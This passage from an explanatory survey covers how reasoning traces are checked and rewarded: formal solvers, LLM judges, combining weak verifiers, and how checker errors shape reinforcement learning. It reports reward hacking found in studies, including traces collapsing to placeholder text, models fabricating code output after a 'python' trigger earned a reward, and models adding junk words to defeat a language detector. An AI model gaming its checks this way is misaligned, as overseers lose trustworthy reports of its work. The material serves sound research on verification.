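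Removing each step in turn and repeating the proof would identify the unused steps, but this requires one prover call per step. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for process reward models, treats such redundancy as a problem of efficiency and clarity, not correctness. Redundancy becomes more serious if the checker scores a trace by its share of true steps. Adding six irrelevant true steps to a trace with two true steps out of four would raise its score from 50% to 80%.

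### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

MATP deletes sentences with phrases such as "possible" or "not necessarily" before it translates a trace, so the prover cannot distinguish a cautious argument from an overconfident one. Ordinary first-order logic can express that a conclusion must be true, but it has no built-in measure of how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion.

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A reasoning trace contains the correct figures but ends with the conclusion that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 90 with the disease and 495 without it would test positive, so the chance that the patient has the disease is 90/585, or about 15%.

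A solver would report that the diagnosis is possible but does not follow from the premises, even if its chance of being correct were 99.9%. If developers reject every conclusion of this kind, they discard most medical and scientific reasoning, but if they accept every conclusion that doesn't contradict the premises, they also accept the overconfident diagnosis.

The same choice arises when a trace treats a correlation as a cause, as in "People who take vitamin D catch fewer colds, so vitamin D prevents colds." The first part may be true only because people who take supplements also look after their health in other ways. But the causal claim doesn't contradict the evidence, and a bridging premise such as "habits that go with less illness prevent illness" makes it follow. Look-up might also support the claim if the retrieved article contains the same mistake.

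For probabilities, a checker would also need to do a calculation, using base rates that the source may not give. For causal claims, it could require evidence against the main alternatives, such as a common cause or reverse causation, but getting that evidence often takes a specialist or a randomised trial. An easier test would flag any place where "associated with" in the source becomes "causes" in the trace. This would catch the change in wording but could not establish whether the stronger claim is true.

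### An argument that did not produce the answer

A model can settle on an answer and then write an argument that had no influence on it. In one example, a model solving a small sudoku restates the rules, says it will deduce the missing numbers, and then gives its answer. Nothing in the text is false. A checker that reads only the text cannot tell how the model reached the answer, even when the written argument is detailed and valid.

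Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied the problem by cutting traces short. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is:

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability the model gives to its final answer when it must answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

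If the probability is 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0 and the trace made no measurable difference. Suppose instead that it is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 after that. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is about 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the change comes after the first tenth and the model spends the rest of the trace checking its work, CIR is only about 0.05. A low value can therefore mean either that the trace had little effect or that its effect came early.

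The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace is explicit enough for someone else to follow. A program removes the stated answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then works out an answer from the trace twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can score 1 with some steps missing.

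The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, rewarding only the final answer. During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The team then repeated the training with models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those that didn't. Where at least one measure ended high, writing a trace raised accuracy by 18 points. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on how CIR treats early decisions. In one extreme case, a Llama model's traces for a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

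Harder problems gave the opposite result. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. So training on answers does not always weaken the link between the trace and the answer, and it may do so mainly when a model can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning.

However, an argument can score high and still be wrong. A sample trace from the MATH experiment finds the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square of area 4.5 with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). The trace describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region. By coincidence, the triangle's area is also 4.5. A solver could reject the false corners, but CIR and SR would not test them.

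Yu and colleagues also added CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on answers alone. Training on 64 worked traces before reinforcement learning raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 on eight tasks where both had been near zero. The CIR reward cut each trace at ten points instead of at every token to save computation, but it still requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. SR needs two extra model calls per trace, and the team lacked the resources to repeat its SR training with different random seeds.

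### How well language models find subtle errors

Several of these additional checks depend on a language model to detect errors that the formal tools miss. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how well three models do this. They took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step near the middle of each with a plausible one that did not follow from the steps before it.

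| Judge | Flagged the replaced step | Flagged the original step | Found an error in an unaltered solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

The first two columns come from a test in which the judge was given one step and everything before it. When the judges were given the whole solution, they raised many more false alarms. The best judge, o4-mini, identified the exact altered step in 68.0% of cases.

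The judges were worse at detecting missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, and the judges still rated completeness at about 3 out of 4. How much they overrated it is uncertain, because GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, produced the reference scores with access to the deleted steps.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness on PRMBench. Four small or inexpensive models located the first error in 71% to 77% of solutions with unsound steps, but in only 48% to 59% of a group that included solutions with missing conditions. Telling the models the right answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, so an answer key is unlikely to solve the problem.

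Errors by strong models on difficult problems are harder to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems and counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the strongest process reward models scored between 0.35 and 0.60 out of 1 on balanced F1. Stronger judges have since appeared, so all these scores may understate what is now possible.

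### When a partial check is still useful

One reply to these problems is that no check has to catch everything. A solver that reliably removes invalid steps is useful even if it misses omitted exceptions, as long as its users know it misses them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks, such as verifying arithmetic or replaying a tool call, over judging whether a trace looks plausible.

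The reply holds if people or other checkers keep looking for errors outside the stated scope. Suppose that 30 of 100 traces are flawed, and the checker catches all 20 whose errors are within its scope but none of the other 10. Removing the 20 lowers the flawed share from 30% to 12.5% (10 of the remaining 80), but if people then stop reading the accepted traces, 10 flawed ones get through. A reader who caught 80% of all flawed traces would have let only 6 through without the checker. In this example, replacing the reader with the checker lets more flawed traces through whenever the reader would have caught more than two thirds of them.

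The stated scope also has to be specific enough to act on. A caseworker handling Charlie's claim would know to look for the clause about marriage if the verdict were "Follows from the age and residence rules; exclusions not checked" rather than just "Verified". The reply is weaker when a program turns the same verdict into a training reward of 1, because the number doesn't include the warning about exclusions.

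## Turning verdicts into labels and combining checkers

A developer can use a checker's verdicts to choose which traces a model trains on, to train a process reward model, or to set rewards directly during reinforcement learning.

Filtering traces is the simplest way to use a checker's verdicts. The checker runs once per trace before training starts, so it can be slow, and people can inspect the selected data. But a filter gives one verdict for a whole trace, so it discards a trace with nine good steps and one bad one, and the model gets no signal about which step was bad. The gains can also be small, as they were for traces selected using VeriCoT's verdicts.

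A process reward model extends a checker to text the checker can't process. The developer runs the checker where it works and trains the reward model to predict its verdicts. The reward model can then score any text, but it adds errors of its own. Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argues that models can game a learned scorer of steps, whereas a programmed test of a step is "checked rather than predicted".

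Rewarding steps with the checker itself avoids the second model's errors, but the checker must be fast enough to run on every trace during training. Models can game programmed checks too, because a program can measure the wrong thing. For example, the knowledge-graph reward ignored the direction of relations.

### Undecided verdicts

All three uses need a rule for verdicts such as "not found", "unknown" and "no proof found". Suppose a trace has five steps, of which the checker accepts two, rejects one and cannot decide two. The trace's score, the share of its steps that pass, depends heavily on the rule:

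| Undecided steps count as | Score | Score if the model makes the rejected step too vague to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Passes | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Missing labels | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% |

Counting undecided steps as failures penalises correct steps that are hard to check, but it also means a model can't gain by writing vague steps. Counting them as passes is reasonable when most undecided steps are harmless, such as a sentence that announces a plan. Treating them as missing labels avoids assigning a verdict without evidence, but the missing labels tend to be for unusual or difficult steps. A process reward model trained on the remaining labels therefore has few examples of the steps where it most needs training.

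Some systems treat a missing claim differently depending on why it is missing. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to analyse chess positions. They left a type of claim out of the average if it did not apply to the position, but gave a score of zero if the model omitted a required claim, so the model could not improve its score by saying less.

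Developers can also leave some items undecided on purpose. *VStress* (2026) takes five noisy verdicts on each item and abstains unless at least four agree. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, at least four agree on 74% of items, and the agreed verdict is right on 99% of those items. A simple majority would decide every item but be right on only 94% of them.

### FoVer: training on labelled formal solutions

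Kamoi and colleagues used their method, FoVer, to train process reward models. It avoids translating reasoning traces into logic by having models write the solutions in formal notation from the start. The training set has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, from two kinds of task:

- **Formal logic.** Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tried to prove or disprove a hypothesis from a list of facts, and Z3 tested each step.
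- **Word problems.** Qwen turned grade-school problems and candidate answers into statements for the proof assistant Isabelle, then wrote proofs. Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To test one step alone, a program marked all the others "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof.

In one logic problem, the model inferred "not B" from "not BA", where B and BA are unrelated symbols. Z3 rejected the step. Another fact in the problem established "not B", so the conclusion was true but the inference was wrong. Monte Carlo roll-outs would probably have missed this error, as they would the one in the 16/64 trace.

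Producing the labels also takes little compute. Z3 took less than ten minutes for the logic problems, and Isabelle took about three seconds per step. Neither needed a graphics processor.

Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models to respond "correct" or "incorrect" to each step, and used the probability of "correct" as the step's score. They then tested these process reward models on reasoning in ordinary language. On ProcessBench they measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50, and 100 is perfect. They also had each model choose the best of seven solutions to a problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step score.

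| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average AUROC | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Best of 7, mathematics (% right) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Best of 7, logic (% right) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |

#### Why better error detection barely improved selection

AUROC rose by almost ten points for both models, but accuracy in mathematics rose by less than two. Part of the gap arises because selection cannot change accuracy when all seven solutions have the same answer. The published comparison does not include the accuracy that perfect selection would reach, so it is unclear how much improvement was possible.

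The two tests also measure different abilities. AUROC compares steps from different problems, so a scorer can do well partly by giving low scores to steps in hard problems, where errors are more common. That doesn't help it choose among seven solutions to the same problem. A scorer that correctly rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning gets credit on ProcessBench but may lose a point in selection.

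When a solution's score is its lowest step score, a single false alarm lowers the score of the whole solution. If a scorer independently gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, about 40% of sound ten-step solutions will contain at least one such mistake. Training on formal labels may add more of them. For example, one solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for an integer, which could not affect the answer. The original Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the trained one scored it 0.68.

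The mathematics gains are statistically significant but uneven. Most of Llama's gain came from one test, AQuA, where its accuracy rose from 66.1% to 71.7%. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 54.4% to 53.6%. On three tests of everyday reasoning, which is unlike the training data, Llama's average rose from 74.0% to 80.0%, but Qwen's rose only from 69.7% to 70.7%. A newer model, Qwen 3 4B, improved its average over five tests from 86.5% to 87.2%. The benefit may therefore be smaller for models that already judge steps well.

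#### Errors that FoVer's labels cannot contain

FoVer's step labels record whether a step follows from the formal premises, so they can't show that the premises misrepresent the question. In one training example, the premises define Simon's age in 2010 as his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes him more than 2,000 years old. The step that substitutes his current age, 57, into this formula is labeled "correct". Only the next step, which replaces the expression in brackets with 83, is labeled "incorrect".

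The labels also never mark a true step as wrong for being irrelevant or for ignoring an exception that the premises omit. Errors that depend on ordinary language, such as using "light" in two senses, do not arise when the solution consists of symbols. The trained model may still catch some of these errors using what it learned before FoVer, but the labels include no examples of them.

Checking steps separately can also miss circular reasoning. Suppose a solution assumes A and then concludes that A is proved. Each step passes if the checker treats the earlier ones as established, even though the solution has assumed what it set out to prove. Kamoi and colleagues left problems with temporary assumptions out of the logic data, and suggest combining the step checks with a check of the whole solution.

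### Verifiable process supervision: rewarding checkable claims

Kim and colleagues put the checker directly into the reward. They call their method verifiable process supervision, and it works as follows:

1. They fine-tune a model on 10,000 synthetic traces with a fixed structure. Each trace discusses three candidate chess moves, with claims about captures, checks, the likely continuation and the chance of winning.
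2. During reinforcement learning, a program finds these claims by their wording and compares them with the rules of chess or with an analysis by Stockfish, a strong chess program.
3. The program also checks that the final move is the one to which the trace gave the highest chance of winning.

A numerical claim can earn partial credit. For the chance of winning, an error of up to 0.1 percentage points earns full credit, and the credit then falls steadily to zero at 10 points. If Stockfish gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the claim earns about half. The total reward is:

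R = format reward + accuracy reward + λ × (weighted average of claim scores)

The constant λ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how much the claims count. The weights within the average change during training. Each type of claim gets a weight proportional to e^((1 − μ)/T), where μ is that type's recent average score and T controls how sharply the weights differ. With T = 1 and two types of claim averaging 0.9 and 0.1, the easier one gets a weight of 0.31 and the harder one 0.69. A minimum weight keeps easy claims from dropping out of the average. In training, the weight for identifying checks soon fell to the minimum of 0.05, while the weight for predicting the continuation rose to 0.24.

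The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Best move found | Final move matches the trace's own estimates | Captures described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 39.9% |
| + accuracy reward | 53.4% | 72.1% | 21.5% |
| + accuracy and claim rewards | 53.6% | 97.8% | 61.5% |

Rewarding only the move greatly improved play but made the traces worse. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ended up contradicting its own estimates in nearly 70% of positions. Adding the claim rewards prevented this without reducing accuracy.

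Better scores on the claims are unsurprising because those scores were part of the reward. The estimates of the chance of winning also remained poor, with an average error of 21.8 percentage points, compared with 31.0 after fine-tuning and 45.2 with the accuracy reward alone. These averages include missing estimates, each counted as an error of 100 points.

Intervening on the trace gives better evidence that it mattered. When Kim and colleagues altered the order of the estimates in a finished trace, the model trained on claim rewards changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on the accuracy reward alone.

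They also tried rewarding traces with scores from GPT-4o-mini. Two other language models rated the resulting traces lower than those rewarded by the programmed checks (2.2 against 3.4 out of 5, and 2.6 against 3.5). GPT-4o-mini seemed to score traces more for a hesitant, self-questioning style than for correct claims.

With the claim rewards, the share of correct calculations by a small Qwen model on GSM8K rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, but its accuracy stayed at about 76%. The check covers only the arithmetic, so it would accept 6 × 4 = 24 even if the problem didn't call for multiplication.

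The method depends on having the facts in advance. Stockfish analysed every training position before reinforcement learning began, and chess has fixed rules for what counts as a capture or a check. A developer working on medical reasoning could check whether a trace copies a blood test result correctly, but has no equivalent of Stockfish to estimate the chance that a diagnosis is right. Even Stockfish's numbers are estimates, and a model trained on them may learn Stockfish's mistakes.

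### Estimating accuracy without true labels

When no single source is reliable enough, a developer can combine several. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes a general way to do this. Users write small programs, called labelling functions, that each vote 1 or −1 on an item, or 0 to abstain, so an undecided verdict counts as a missing label. To decide whether a sentence claims that a gene causes a disease, one function might look the pair up in a knowledge base, while another searches the sentence for a word such as "causes".

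In the simplest version, each function has a fixed chance of voting and a fixed chance of being right when it votes. Ratner and colleagues find the values that best explain the votes, without seeing any true labels. The information comes from how often the functions agree. If two functions have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, then:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose three checkers A, B and C always vote, and A agrees with B on 74% of traces, A with C on 66%, and B with C on 62%. To solve for their accuracies, we double each agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each result is the product of the two checkers' values of (2 × accuracy − 1). A's value squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its value is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. It assumes that each checker does better than chance and is as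 accurate on sound traces as on flawed ones.

Each checker's accuracy then determines how much its vote counts. When sound and flawed traces are equally common, the right weight is the natural logarithm of accuracy/(1 − accuracy), which is 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C. If B and C both disagree with A, they narrowly outvote it, because their combined weight is 2.23 (summed before rounding) and A's is 2.20.

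The calculation fails badly if the checkers' errors are not independent. Suppose C copies B, so both are 80% accurate and always agree. A, still 90% accurate, agrees with each of them on 74% of traces. The formula then estimates A's accuracy at 74% and that of B and C at 100%. Because copying inflates the estimates for B and C, A loses its influence on the combined label even though it is the most accurate checker.

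Ratner and colleagues let users specify which functions depend on each other. The later system *Snorkel* (2017) learns from the functions' votes which pairs to treat as correlated, to avoid "double counting" similar rules. Both methods can account for a dependence only after the user or the system has identified it.

#### Weaver: weighting language-model judges

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, applied the idea to 33 language-model judges and reward models. Their system, Weaver, turns each score into an accept or reject vote and drops the least reliable checkers. It then estimates separate acceptance rates for right and wrong responses. If checkers i and j accept right responses at rates tᵢ and tⱼ and wrong ones at rates fᵢ and fⱼ, and a share p of responses is right, then:

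share accepted by both = p tᵢ tⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢ fⱼ

Weaver finds the rates that best fit such equations for all pairs of checkers. It estimates p from true labels on 1% of the questions. Each equation holds only if the two checkers' votes are independent among right responses and among wrong ones.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and each method selected one:

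| Selection method | Average share right |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

The table exaggerates the benefit of weighting, because Weaver used more checkers than the unweighted average did. When both methods used the same checkers, Weaver's advantage ranged from 2.4% to 10.1%. Gains also shrank as the team added checkers, and the team attributes this partly to biases the checkers share on hard questions. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) lists sufficient diversity among checkers as one of Weaver's core assumptions.

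In these experiments, a response is good if its final answer is right, so Weaver would count the 16/64 trace as a success. The results don't show whether the traces Weaver selected were sound.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance while using a tiny fraction of the compute. A developer could similarly use combined verdicts as labels to train a process reward model.

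### When two checkers make the same mistakes

Weighted voting suits checkers that test the same property. Requiring all of them to accept is another option, but how much it helps depends on how independent they are. A knowledge base checks whether premises are true, and a solver checks whether inferences follow from them. A sound trace has to pass both tests, but a vote could let valid inferences outweigh a false premise.

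Take 100 traces, of which 60 are sound, and two checkers that each accept 90% of sound traces and 20% of flawed ones. One checker alone accepts 54 sound traces and 8 flawed ones, so 87% of accepted traces are sound. Requiring both to accept gives:

| Second checker | Sound traces accepted | Flawed traces accepted | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 48.6 | 1.6 | 97% |
| Accepts half of the flawed traces the first accepted | 48.6 | 4 | 92% |
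| Repeats the first | 54 | 8 | 87% |

Two checkers can look independent and still share a component:

- **One translator.** If it silently corrects a false step, Z3 and Lean will both accept the corrected version.
- **One source text.** If the document given to the checkers lacks the clause that excludes married children, every checker will find Charlie eligible for benefits.
- **Similar models.** *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites work that traces shared errors among language-model judges to common training artefacts and to features of style.

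Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how reliable answers are after passing several checks. In his example, half of the answers are right, and each check accepts all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks' errors are independent, 99.8% of answers that pass five checks are right. If verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% are right, so assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of about 20. The gap arises because wrong answers that pass several checks are the ones most likely to pass the next one. Han tested his formulas only on simulated data.

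Errors that every checker accepts limit the share of accepted traces that are sound, and further checks cannot raise that limit. Suppose 4 of the 40 flawed traces contain such an error. Even if the checkers accept all 60 sound traces and eventually reject the other 36 flawed ones, only 60 of the 64 accepted traces, or 94%, are sound. Real checkers also reject some sound traces, and Han shows that adding correlated checks can then lower the share of accepted answers that are right.

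He recommends using a different kind of model, medium or evidence for the second check instead of adding more checks of the same kind. Changing the model may not be enough. In a test he cites, nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A calculation that bypasses the shared component may help more. For example, a second prover could also prove Kimina's faulty translation of the 3^x = 5 step, but multiplying 5 by 3² would expose the error.

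## How checker errors affect training

Combining checkers reduces errors but does not eliminate them, so a model trained on their verdicts will learn from some wrong ones. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic. A checker's errors are random if it accepts every flawed trace with the same probability and rejects every sound one with the same probability. They are systematic if they depend on the trace's content, as when a checker accepts any trace that contains a certain word or rejects any answer written as a fraction. A model can't influence random errors, but it can learn to trigger systematic errors that raise its reward and avoid those that lower it.

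### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

GRPO gives each trace a score called its group-relative advantage. Suppose a model writes eight traces for a problem and the checker accepts three, one of which is flawed. Each accepted trace, including the flawed one, gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each rejected trace gets about −0.77.

If the checker accepted the flawed trace by chance, it will probably reject similar traces in later groups, and their negative advantages will tend to undo the effect. If the error is systematic, traces with the flaw get a positive advantage whenever the checker rejects another trace in the group, so the flaw becomes more common. Once all eight traces contain it, the checker accepts them all, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

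### The case that errors only slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that a noisy checker usually changes how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns. Their theory depends on one number:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

A checker's true positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. On average, the advantage of right answers is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of a model's answers are right, a perfect checker has J = 1 and σ = 0.5, so the gap is 2. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7 and a gap of about 1.4, which is smaller but still favours right answers.

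In the simplest version of the theory, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the model improves if J is above zero and gets worse if J is below zero. The rate is zero when p = 1, because training cannot reinforce right answers that the model never produces.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random and ran each setting five times:

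| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model solved 12.8% of the problems before training, so the results match the predicted direction in every row. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version, and the theory predicts that with this penalty, a lower J leads to lower final accuracy.

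The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. A possible reason is that, under the formula, J/σ for a problem the model solves 13% of the time is about 1.6 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 if all are false positives. The theory predicts the opposite order late in training, so this comparison may not hold for a model that already solves most problems.

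Models also tolerated a lot of random error in other experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

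Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild error because it flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. In the example above, the five rejected traces would get +0.77 and the three accepted ones −1.29. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel the signal from another 20%, leaving 60% of the original signal on average. Reversing the verdicts on single responses does more damage because it changes the order of responses within the group. The best score with no errors was 0.900. At a 10% error rate, it was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single responses reversed, although the last figure comes from only two runs.

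Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

#### The assumption of randomness

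Rad and colleagues decided each flip independently at random. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, which they point out does not model a checker with persistent blind spots. A model in either experiment had no way to learn which wrong answers would pass.

J can be misleading when a checker's errors are systematic. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of sound traces and 20% of flawed ones has a J of 0.7. Suppose all the flawed traces it accepts share one bad habit, and it accepts every trace with that habit. J is still 0.7, but the checker accepts only 90% of sound traces, so training will favour the habit over sound reasoning.

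Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether a program would pass, and whose errors are closer to those of a real checker. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. This pattern is consistent with the model learning to satisfy the judge, but the researchers did only one run per judge and did not identify what the model exploited.

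### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO that calculates advantages as GRPO does. Because they knew every right answer, they could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

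The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
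| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives caused either a plateau, in which accuracy stopped rising well below the clean result, or a collapse.

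Systematic false negatives do less harm when the model can find another way to present a right answer. When the checker rejected answers with a formula marker, the model stopped using the marker and then learned as usual. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then improved at the arithmetic. If the checker rejects every answer in a subject, changing the presentation doesn't help, because no response on that subject can earn a reward.

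Accepting nearly right answers caused a plateau for a different reason. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get close. The answers in nearly every group then received equal rewards, which made their advantages zero, so further training did little to make the models' answers exact.

#### Why "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" a collapse

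Both words guaranteed a reward, but the model worked differently with each. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then did the sum step by step, mostly correctly. When the trigger was "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate each response's advantage using true correctness, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. If three of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. A trigger word that appears in two right responses and two wrong ones then has a conditional advantage of about +0.26, while one that appears only in wrong responses has −0.77.

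A trigger with a positive conditional advantage tends to spread along with correct work. Once every response contains it, the advantages fall to zero and the model stops improving, but it keeps the arithmetic it has learned. A trigger with a negative conditional advantage can also spread, because the checker always accepts it while ordinary attempts sometimes fail. The model then replaces a method that often works with one that doesn't, and the reward never reverses this change.

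The outcome also depends on how often the trigger appears at the start. The team repeated the experiment with about 60 short phrases as triggers, including these four:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
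| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model stopped using it before the false reward could reinforce it.

#### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

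A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while one that accepted wrong answers only if they contained the word "python" lowered it by 85. The random checker had a much higher error rate at first, but the model could not raise it. The other checker's error rate started low because the word was rare, but it could grow until the checker accepted nearly everything.

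Another test compared a rule that accepts nearly right answers on either side of the correct value with one that accepts them on only one side. The one-sided rule accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas accepting errors on both sides doesn't favor either direction.

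The same planted error can also ruin one model's training and leave another's unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the false reward and learned normally. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same delay, plateau and collapse as the smaller ones, so size alone did not protect against the error.

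When the true checker supplied the rewards on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required correct rewards on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### What a training record can reveal about accepted errors

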